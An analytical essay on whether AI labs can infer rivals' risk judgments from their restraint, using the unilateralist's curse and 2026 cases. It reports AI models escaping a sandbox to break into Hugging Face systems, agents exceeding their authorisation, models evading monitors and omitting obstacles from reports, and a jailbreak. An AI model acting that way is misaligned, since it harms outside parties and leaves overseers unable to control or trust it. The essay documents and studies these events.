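# Inferring Rival AI Labs' Risk Judgments from Their Restraint

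## Why a lab that proceeds alone needs to know what its rivals believe

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The most capable models of the day are called frontier models. Sometimes a lab shows restraint by not training, using or releasing a model when outsiders think it could, by delaying the step, or by limiting it to selected partners. The decision may reflect a risk judgment, the lab's private estimate of how likely and how bad the resulting harm would be. Other labs see the restraint but seldom know the judgment behind it. This matters most to a lab that is about to do something its rivals have so far not done, because it may be the one that has misjudged the danger.

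In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. In the model's system card (the document in which a lab describes a model's abilities and tests), Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of the large jump in capabilities. That spring, OpenAI had a model of similar skill, GPT-5.5, that anyone could use in ChatGPT. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran both through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the attack, did so in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's testers also needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that got GPT-5.5 to comply with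 every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Neither the test scores nor later events settle whether OpenAI was right to see Anthropic as too worried or whether OpenAI had missed something. The scores changed between rounds. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a later round in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Less than three months after declaring that no existing safeguards were sufficient, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general release with new safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Perhaps the danger was real and the safeguards took that long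 to build, or perhaps Anthropic had overrated the danger.

With one lab on each side, neither has much reason to think its own view is the unusual one. Suppose instead that five labs each have a model with the same new ability. Four have not released theirs, and the fifth is ready to. The fifth lab has run its tests and believes the good outweighs the harm, but the other four have presumably run tests too.

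### The most optimistic actor decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this predicament in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the one most optimistic about it decides for everybody, so harmful steps happen too often. One of their examples is the European rabbit. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced it, and it took only one, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin, who in 1859 thought that a few rabbits could do little harm.

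Their model is short. N actors consider the same step. The step has a true value V for the common good, which is negative if the world would be better off without it, and nobody knows V. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out above zero. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, an actor goes wrong when its error is larger than −V, and the chance of that is 1 − F(−V). All N actors escape the mistake with probability F(−V)^N. So the chance that at least one of them makes it is

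P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so a typical error is about 1 in size. Reading off a curve, they report that with five actors, a step whose true value is about −1 goes ahead half of the time. The halfway point is nearer −1.13. At exactly −1, the formula gives a 16 percent chance that the step goes ahead with one actor, 29 percent with two, 58 percent with five, and 82 percent with ten.

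No actor in the model is greedy or reckless, and their estimates are too low as often as too high. The average of the five estimates would be a good guide to V, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone takes the step, and it is on average about 1.2 too high. Pessimistic errors do almost no damage. If the step is good, with a true value of +1, nobody takes it only when all five actors underestimate it by enough to hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

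### Assuming that one is the optimist

An actor can correct for this without talking to anyone. Its choice matters only if every other actor holds back, because otherwise the step happens anyway. It should therefore estimate the step's value assuming that all the others have held back and that it is the most optimistic actor.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious this makes an actor when good and bad steps are equally common (V follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1) and each actor's evidence is as noisy as before. An actor with no peers should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

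The figure of 0.54 is the estimate at which an actor is indifferent between proceeding and holding back, once it takes its rival's restraint into account. Extreme values of V are rare, so an actor with that estimate should, on its own evidence, expect V to be about half as large, or 0.27. If a second actor following the same rule has held back, its estimate must have been below 0.54. Taking this into account lowers the first actor's expected value of V from 0.27 to zero. With four actors, one whose estimate is 1 should expect V to be 0.5 on its own evidence, and the other three actors' abstentions lower that to zero.

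Economists had already found the same structure in auctions. Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 Nobel memorial prize in economics, studied sales of things whose value is unknown beforehand but the same for every buyer, with drilling rights as the standard example. Wilson saw one bidder's estimates from the inside and was startled at "how bad their information was", as he told Stanford News in *The bid picture*. The winner of such an auction is likely to be the bidder who overestimated most, which is known as the winner's curse. Rational bidders therefore offer less than their own best estimate, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) explains in its account of Wilson's theory. They bid what the thing is worth on the assumption that they win, and a lab sets its threshold in the same way. Unlike bidders, who want a purchase that is good for themselves, the actors in the unilateralist's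 curse are all trying to do what is good for everyone.

A lab in the position of the fifth one above can see that the others abstained and doesn't have to imagine it. But it can't see how strongly they felt about release, and a threshold is a blunt substitute for that knowledge. If the fifth lab puts the value of release at +0.8, the four others would abstain whether each privately put it at −0.1 or at −1.5. In the first case, the average of all five is slightly positive and release is a close call. In the second, the average is about −1 and release is a bad mistake.

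If the rivals know about the curse and apply the threshold themselves, their restraint shows only that their estimates were below the threshold, not that they were below zero. A rival may think a step mildly good and still hold back, as the theory recommends. The more careful rivals are about the curse, the less a lab can infer from each abstention.

Pooling the evidence would remove the difficulty, and in simulations by Bostrom and colleagues even a simple majority vote comes close to the best achievable result. For actors who cannot confer, they suggest that each go ahead only if it judges that most of those able to take the step would vote for it. A lab following this rule must predict its rivals' votes. Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help somewhat even when the predictions are poor, provided that the optimists realise they are optimists. But much of the evidence available to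 an AI lab for these predictions is its rivals' restraint.

### What has to be true of the rivals

A lab can treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that the step is dangerous, and calculate how far to adjust its own estimate, only if the rivals resemble the actors in the model. Each rival must care only about the common good, have judged the step independently, and have been able to take it. All three assumptions are doubtful for competing companies.

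Concerns about profit can lead a lab to hold back a model it thinks is safe. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a commentary from around when Mythos Preview was announced, listed cost as another obstacle to release because Anthropic had said the model was very expensive to serve.

A lab may have to limit a release for legal reasons. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its later model GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked it to. A lab may also display caution for the sake of its reputation, whatever it believes. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to reassure both governments and investors before selling shares to the public. Or a rival may have nothing comparable to release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Google was reportedly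 still building a model to close the gap in coding (吕, 2026, *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先*).

In an auction for drilling rights, a bidder who drops out for lack of cash reveals nothing about the oil. Likewise, a lab that holds back for any of these reasons reveals nothing about the risk, with one exception. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors cannot take a step only because they judged it bad long ago and stopped developing the means. Leaving them out of the count would bias it towards those who always liked the idea.

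A failure of independence is harder to notice. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the whole argument, imagines a population in which nine in ten people take their opinions from the same guru. Their agreement is worth about as much as the guru's opinion alone. Labs that rely on the same outside test or the same few papers are in a similar position, so four abstentions may carry little more weight than one. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede in a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that real actors will often share information, start from different assumptions and not know how many others there are. They write that the model can accommodate this but becomes far more complex.

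The model also assumes that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it, but labs often believe that it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a winner-takes-all race to build artificial general intelligence in which each side may think its own safeguards are better than its rival's. In this race, greater fear of catastrophe makes an actor more willing to move first, because it wants to keep the other from winning. A lab that reasons this way may see its rivals' restraint as a chance to get ahead. But if the rivals are holding back and will continue to do so, the lab has less reason to pre-empt them.

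Some critics accept the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but doubt how often it matters. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, since later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such protection is in place, and he names future AI as a case that combines a new technology, weak regulation and a small chance of disaster. By August 2026, American labs faced a voluntary federal review of their models, but the government had not published the details, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A lab can hardly rely on that review as the drug researcher relies on clinical trials.

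*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that people who acted against the consensus, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, have done far more good than harm, and that plenty of forces already discourage them. Bostrom and colleagues grant that the historical record may look like this. They reply that where some other pressure makes people too timid, the curse can do good on balance by bringing the amount of solo action closer to the right level. Whether this applies to a lab depends on whether the other pressures on it favour caution or release, and competition for customers favours release.

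Finally, the step a lab holds back from may be training a model, using it for its own work, or offering it to others, and restraint in one of these does not imply restraint in the rest. Anthropic recently postponed the pretraining of a model, the first large phase of its training, to strengthen safeguards, according to *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026) on the Chinese broadcaster's site 央广网. Earlier in the year it had a stronger model, known only as Model 2, that it did not plan to release but used heavily for coding and other internal tasks. In a statement to Axios for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called this routine and said the model was one of many exploratory versions that it never intends to release. A rival would have been wrong to infer from Model 2's absence from the market that Anthropic had decided against building such a model.

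## The view that rivals' restraint is evidence of danger

The most direct reading of a lab's restraint is that the lab looked for danger and found it. A lab publishes only some of what it learns from testing a model, and its staff may have used the model for weeks before outsiders hear of it. On this view, a decision to hold back reflects evidence that outsiders could not collect.

*Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview as "evidence of seriousness". To infer from Anthropic's seriousness that the model is dangerous, a rival has to assume that a serious lab releases a model when its tests look good and holds it back when they look bad. If that assumption is right, the rival can quantify the danger.

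### Three silent rivals and one favourable test

Suppose four labs could each release a model with the same new ability. Release is either dangerous or safe, and before any testing the two are equally likely. Each lab runs its own test, which gives the right answer 75 percent of the time, and the labs' errors are independent. A lab holds back only if its test comes out "dangerous". Three labs have held back, and the fourth lab's test comes out "safe".

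If release is dangerous, a given rival holds back 75 percent of the time, and if release is safe, 25 percent of the time. Its restraint is therefore three times as probable in the dangerous case. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of danger by its own ratio. The fourth lab's "safe" result is three times as probable if release is safe, so it multiplies the odds by 1/3. Starting from even odds,

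odds of danger = 3 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 9 to 1

which is a probability of 90 percent. On its own test alone, the lab would have said 25 percent.

The lab reaches this figure without assuming that its rivals are any better at testing than it is. One rival's restraint cancels the lab's own result, and the restraint of the other two raises the odds of danger to 9 to 1. The lab's own test would have to be right more than 27 times in 28 for the lab to still think release more likely safe than dangerous. Even a lab that initially thought safety nine times as likely as danger would end at even odds.

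### When rivals reason about the curse too

The calculation assumes that a lab holds back only if its own test comes out "dangerous". A lab that understands the unilateralist's curse might hold back even without that result. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point using a result about juries from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998).

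When a conviction has to be unanimous, one juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately leans towards innocence may reason that in that case the others must have seen evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. A lab deciding whether to release a model is in much the same position, since one lab is enough to make the release happen.

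The post asks whether it could be an equilibrium for every actor simply to follow its own test. In an equilibrium, no actor can do better by changing its behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Take an actor whose test came out "safe". As in the original model of the curse, it should consider only the case in which all the others hold back. If they are following their tests, each of them must have had a "dangerous" result. With n actors and tests that are right with probability p, the probability that the step is safe is then

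1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

For four labs and 75 percent accuracy this comes to 10 percent, as before, but the lab has now reached that figure without seeing anyone hold back. If there are three or more actors and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the calculation never favours going ahead. The actor should therefore ignore its "safe" result and stay silent, so it is not an equilibrium for every actor to follow its own test.

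If every actor draws this conclusion, they all stay silent whatever their tests show, and no one can infer anything about the tests from their silence. An actor with a "safe" result then has only that result to go on, and should put safety at 75 percent and go ahead. But the others can work this out too, so silence again becomes evidence of danger and the argument repeats.

The post's way out is an equilibrium in which actors randomise. Those with a "dangerous" result hold back, and those with a "safe" result go ahead with some probability r. If the step is dangerous, a given actor stays silent with probability 1 − (1 − p)r. If it is safe, the probability is 1 − pr. The likelihood ratio of one actor's silence is therefore

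L = (1 − (1 − p)r) / (1 − pr)

An actor will randomise only if it is indifferent between proceeding and holding back. When wrongly proceeding and wrongly holding back are equally bad, danger and safety must look equally likely to it, assuming that everyone else is silent. Its own "safe" result puts the odds of danger at 1 to 3, so the others' silence must multiply those odds by 3. With 15 actors, each of the 14 other silences must multiply the odds by the fourteenth root of 3, or about 1.08. Solving for r, the probability that an actor with a "safe" result proceeds, gives roughly 15 percent, the figure in the post.

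Multiplying the odds by 1.08 raises a probability from 50 percent to 52. All 14 silent rivals together provide exactly as much evidence as one "dangerous" test result, and adding more rivals doesn't change that. In the four-lab example, each silence multiplies the odds by 1.44, and the fourth lab ends up with a 50 percent probability of danger instead of 90.

The rivals may know far more than others can infer from their silence. If the 15 actors voted according to their tests, the majority would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. In the randomising equilibrium, some actor takes a dangerous step 43 percent of the time. That is much better than the 99 percent when everyone follows their own test, but worse than the 25 percent error rate of a single actor deciding for all.

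How much a silence is worth also depends on how sure of safety the labs want to be. The post's formula allows for this. Applied to four labs with 75 percent accurate tests, it gives the following:

| Probability of safety a lab requires | Chance that it proceeds after a "safe" test | Likelihood ratio of each silence | Probability of danger after one "safe" test and three silences |
|---|---|---|---|
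| 10% | 100% | 3 | 90% |
| 25% | 82% | 2.1 | 75% |
| 50% | 53% | 1.4 | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 1 | 25% |

The simple calculation therefore holds for reckless rivals. If a lab would release at a 10 percent chance of safety and still holds back, its test must have gone badly. A single test of this quality can never make a lab 90 percent confident of safety, so a lab that requires that much confidence holds back whatever the result, and its restraint is not evidence of danger.

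These ratios are less reliable than they look, because the equilibrium doesn't determine what any one lab does. Identical actors who cannot communicate may do best to share a randomised strategy. In that case, any one of them can change its own probabilities without making the expected outcome worse, as Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*. A rival that always proceeds on a "safe" result and one that never does would be equally rational, but the first's restraint would multiply the odds of danger by 3, while the second's would leave them unchanged.

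Rivals might also hold back because they are following a rule about who decides. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which only the tallest person able to take a step may take it, and everyone else refrains whatever they believe. They doubt that anyone would adopt it, but in their simulations it does almost as well as the individual thresholds. If labs had agreed to let one of them decide, the others' restraint would also reveal nothing about their risk judgments.

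### How people behave in experiments

People may not reason this far. In *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022) gave groups of 12 students almost the same problem. A die roll selected one of two cups, one with three red marbles and one blue, the other with three blue and one red. Each student privately saw one marble from the selected cup, a test that was 75 percent accurate, and then voted on which cup it was. In the rounds that required unanimity, the group's answer was "red" only if all 12 voted red. A student who drew blue and voted red was like a lab that gets a "safe" result and holds back anyway.

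In theory they should have done this 72 percent of the time. They did it 19 percent of the time when everyone voted at once, and 56 percent when they voted in turn and heard the earlier votes. Some students also voted blue after drawing red. Given both habits, a red vote had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in the simultaneous rounds and, as a rough average, 1.3 in the sequential ones. The fourth lab would put the probability of danger at 69 percent if its three rivals behaved like the students who voted at once, and at 43 percent if they behaved like those who voted in turn.

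Students earned $4 for a right answer, $2 for a wrong "blue" and nothing for a wrong "red". Unlike a worried lab's payoffs, these treated missing a safe release as worse than making a dangerous one. If students had been more cautious, silence would presumably have been more common and less informative.

The low figure for simultaneous votes fits what Esponda and Vespa (2012) report in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*. Between 50 and 80 percent of their subjects failed to vote strategically, and neither experience nor hints corrected this. They struggled mainly with drawing conclusions from hypothetical events rather than actual ones. If labs are similar, few of them hold back because they have reasoned about being the lone optimist, which supports the view that restraint reflects test results. Companies may be better at this than students, though. *Rational Unilateralists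 Aren't So Cursed* cites a study by Hendricks and others (2003) in which firms bidding in US federal auctions handled the winner's curse very well. But bidders in such auctions eventually learn what their purchases were worth, while a lab that holds back may never learn whether it was right to.

Labs also watch one another, so the sequential votes are the closer parallel. The students who voted in turn often ignored their own marbles for good reason. After two red votes, a third student who has drawn blue should still put the chance of the red cup at 75 percent, and so should vote red. Every later student has at least as much reason to vote red, so from then on the votes add no information. Economists call this an information cascade. According to the tables in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, students who had drawn blue voted red 104 times in the unanimity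 rounds, and in 87 of those cases the earlier votes justified it. In one round, eight of the 12 students drew blue, all 12 voted red, and the cup was blue. An observer who treated the votes as 12 independent test results would have put the odds on red at more than 500,000 to 1.

The same thing could happen among the four labs. Suppose they decide in turn and hold back whenever danger and safety look equally likely. The first gets a "dangerous" result and holds back. If the second then gets a "safe" result, the two results cancel out and it holds back as well, and the third does the same. The fourth lab can infer only one test result from the other three labs' restraint, and it should put danger at 50 percent.

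### Some evidence and strong evidence

Restraint is some evidence of danger if labs hold back even slightly more often when a step is dangerous than when it is safe, so that the likelihood ratio is above 1. The randomising actors and the students in both kinds of vote meet this condition. Restraint is no evidence of danger if a rival would have held back whatever its test showed. It could even be evidence of safety in the pre-emption race described earlier, in which the most frightened actor is the most eager to move first.

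Rivals' restraint may not be strong enough evidence to overturn a lab's own favourable test. With three rivals and a 75 percent accurate test, danger becomes more likely than safety only if each rival's restraint is more than 1.44 times as likely when the system is dangerous as when it is safe. The ratio was above 1.44 for the students who voted simultaneously, but not for those who voted in turn. Commercial and legal motives, which the calculation leaves out, usually lower the ratio further.

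Even strong evidence of danger need not settle what the lab should do. In his 2016 reply to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong compares the unilateralist's curse to the situation of an entrepreneur whose idea nearly everyone else thinks worthless. Their lack of interest is good reason to expect the venture to fail, but it can still be good that the entrepreneur tries, because a market economy depends on people who pursue such ideas. The comparison works best where failure does little harm and mostly affects those who chose the risk. Armstrong is stricter about large technology companies, which can expose a great many people to an innovation at once. He writes that they should take the curse into account, though this may still leave them free to proceed.

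He also argues that the curse is worse for tail risks (small chances of enormous harm). There is little data on such events, so estimates depend heavily on theory and different actors reach very different conclusions. A lone optimist is then more likely to be badly wrong. But for the same reason, its rivals' tests are probably less reliable, which makes their restraint weaker evidence. If every test in the four-lab example were right 60 percent of the time instead of 75, the fourth lab should put the probability of danger at 69 percent after seeing its three rivals' restraint, even if each rival had followed its own test.

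## The strongest case for the safety reading: OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

The four-lab calculation assumed that labs hold back when their tests look bad and go ahead when they look good. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI came close to doing this in public. It delayed one model, cancelled another and twice paused training, each time giving a safety reason that outsiders could compare with what it did next.

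### From the Hugging Face breach to the release of Astra

In July, several OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and, Fortune (2026) reported, an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra, one of the models OpenAI planned to release next, was not involved.

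Astra raised a different worry. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model. The term comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on which test results would make it add safeguards, delay or stop. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached only High, the level below. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier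 lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

The slowdown went further than that announcement suggested. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this phase of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also built a new system to monitor its models' reasoning and actions during training and testing, which added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) of the activity it covered. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

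OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and reported this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI now judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

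OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The model was harder to oversee than its predecessor in one respect. According to an article by the design company ZURB, it does some of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out in readable steps, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors.

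### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026) wrote in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorisation. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a more specific trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems.

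On 28 September, about a week into the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The model had regressed on honesty and on staying within its authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont described the decision as a delay, but Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release. OpenAI did not abandon the whole 6.1 generation. On 26 October it published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a sibling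 model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which it had tested for behaviours including deceiving users and ignoring warnings.

Training resumed on 1 October, so the second pause lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI justified resuming by saying it had tightened security and barred internet access during training. It had also set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI announced all this only on 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg. For about three weeks, a rival relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still paused.

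Outside organisations have not checked all of the new safeguards. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

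OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, still had a flaw of the kind that sank GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section entitled "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the card's overview, in which OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

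So, seven weeks after cancelling one model partly over honesty, OpenAI released another that was in one respect less candid than the model already on sale. The flaw may have been much milder than GPT-6.1's, but OpenAI's overview compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't settle this. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, thought GPT-6 Astra already seemed "pretty misaligned". He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse.

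### Why it looks like real concern

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, long before it had a model that might reach the Critical threshold or could know what business conditions would be when one did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the August slowdown as a requirement of the framework. A lab can present almost any delay as caution if it chooses its criterion after seeing the results. Announcing the criterion years earlier makes this harder, and the lab's restraint is then closer to the "dangerous" test result in the four-lab example.

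But the threshold explains only part of the episode. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks because of the Hugging Face breach, and it would have had reason to do so even if Astra had scored no higher than its predecessors. GPT-6.1 Astra can't have failed simply by being Critical, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was also Critical. Jain mentioned a "bar", but the published part of her statement gives no score that the model had to reach. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, so the next time it holds a model back, rivals may have to judge that decision against a rule that is only a few months old.

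OpenAI gave unusually specific reasons for the delay. A company hiding a commercial delay can say that it needs more time for testing. It has little to gain from telling customers that its next flagship is less honest than the one they are using, or that it oversteps its authority. OpenAI may not have had much choice about when to admit this, because The Wall Street Journal reported the delay first. But the defects fit the company's testing of other models. It had tested GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope before the delay, and it tested GPT-6.1 Terra for honesty with users afterwards.

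The strongest evidence for the safety reading is that OpenAI held back training and internal use as well as release. If it had only wanted to look careful, delaying a launch would have been enough. Outsiders could not see the two-week pause until OpenAI told them about it, and a pause in training postpones later models too. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If so, the slowdown resembles what economists call a costly signal, an action that reveals a motive because an actor without that motive would not find it worthwhile. When work resumed, OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first, which also fits the safety reading.

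The slowdown was still narrow, since OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout. According to the change log for the GPT-6 system card, OpenAI added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, to the card on 22 September and always-on agents called "dots" on 29 September. Both additions came close to or during the second training pause. A lab might do this because it was worried about its newest systems in particular and thought the others safe, or equally because it wanted to protect its revenue.

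### Other explanations for the same facts

OpenAI has put off the share listing that it was preparing that summer. A company about to face investors has good reason to avoid another breach, which would explain an interest in security and a reluctance to launch a model with known faults. Postponing the listing also reduces the pressure to show investors a new product every few weeks. But concern about investors is a poor explanation for some of what OpenAI said. In August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. He would be unlikely to volunteer that if his main aim were to reassure investors. The safety problems could also have caused the delay to the listing, in which case the delay is not a separate explanation.

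OpenAI was also short of computing capacity, and froze new sign-ups for ChatGPT Pro, one of its paid plans. Training and serving customers compete for the same kind of hardware, so pausing training could free machines for subscribers, and cancelling a popular new model would avoid a surge in demand. This may be the best commercial explanation for the pauses, but it doesn't fit the monitoring system, which increases the computing power used for the work it covers by roughly a fifth. It also fits badly with OpenAI's decision to restart the largest training run on 28 August. The launch of GPT-6 Astra a few days later was likely to increase demand sharply, so a lab trying to save capacity would have waited until after it.

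Several senior people responsible for safety had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. A desire to keep them would explain why OpenAI paused research, which matters to its staff, and why it announced the pause so prominently. It wouldn't explain why the company picked these particular models and security measures. This motive also isn't purely commercial. If researchers threaten to leave because of what they have seen in the models, a pause meant to keep them reflects their judgment of the risk rather than management's. Beaumont attributes the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI's own researchers.

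Pressure from Washington was growing too. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, and the federal government was developing its review process. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision the day before its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting of AI executives with Donald Trump. That timing suggests political pressure, but The Wall Street Journal's report may have forced it. The government had no published power to order the August delay either, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of it "voluntarily". Political pressure explains why OpenAI would want to be seen acting, but it explains much less well why the company stopped reinforcement learning, since the planned reviews concerned models headed for release.

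The security incidents are the hardest of these explanations to separate from concern about danger. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the first pause directly to a model's escape from its sandbox, and a research model's unexpected internet access led to the second. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any company would tighten its security after that, if only to limit embarrassment and legal liability. That explains the isolated test environments, the ban on internet access and the extra monitoring. But the incidents don't explain the Astra delay of 7 August, which followed from a test result for a model that had not taken part in the breach. Nor do they explain why OpenAI cancelled a model because it had become less honest.

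However, a breach is itself evidence of danger, so a lab that pauses after one has learned something about risk, though mostly about its own defences. A rival should therefore be slower to conclude that models of this class are too dangerous for anyone to train.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic could have learned from each other

On 14 August, a week after the Astra announcement, Anthropic took the opposite position, saying that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed its training pause. Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two companies.

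OpenAI's pause should have worried Anthropic less if Anthropic already thought OpenAI's safeguards were probably weak. Suppose Anthropic saw a 50 percent chance that training models of this class was dangerous even with good safeguards. Suppose also that OpenAI would pause 90 percent of the time if such training was dangerous or if its own safeguards were weak, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If Anthropic had put the chance of weak safeguards at only 10 percent, a pause would have been five times as likely if the training was dangerous as if it was not, and Anthropic should have raised its estimate of danger from 50 to 83 percent. But everyone knew about the Hugging Face breach. If Anthropic instead put the chance of weak safeguards at 90 percent, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.1 and the estimate rises only to 52 percent, because OpenAI would probably have paused even if the training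 was not dangerous.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's reasons for pausing may have been more useful to Anthropic than the pause itself. Altman's remark about misalignment in unreleased models concerned a problem that could arise at any lab using similar methods. Anthropic also had its own warning from testing, when its models were accidentally given an internet connection and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

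OpenAI could not infer much just from the fact that Anthropic kept going. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others without strong safeguards moved ahead, as Axios reported. A lab that holds this view may continue even when it is worried. Anthropic's August statement went further, claiming that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI could have compared those safeguards with its own, which would have been more informative than treating Anthropic's decision to continue as evidence against pausing.

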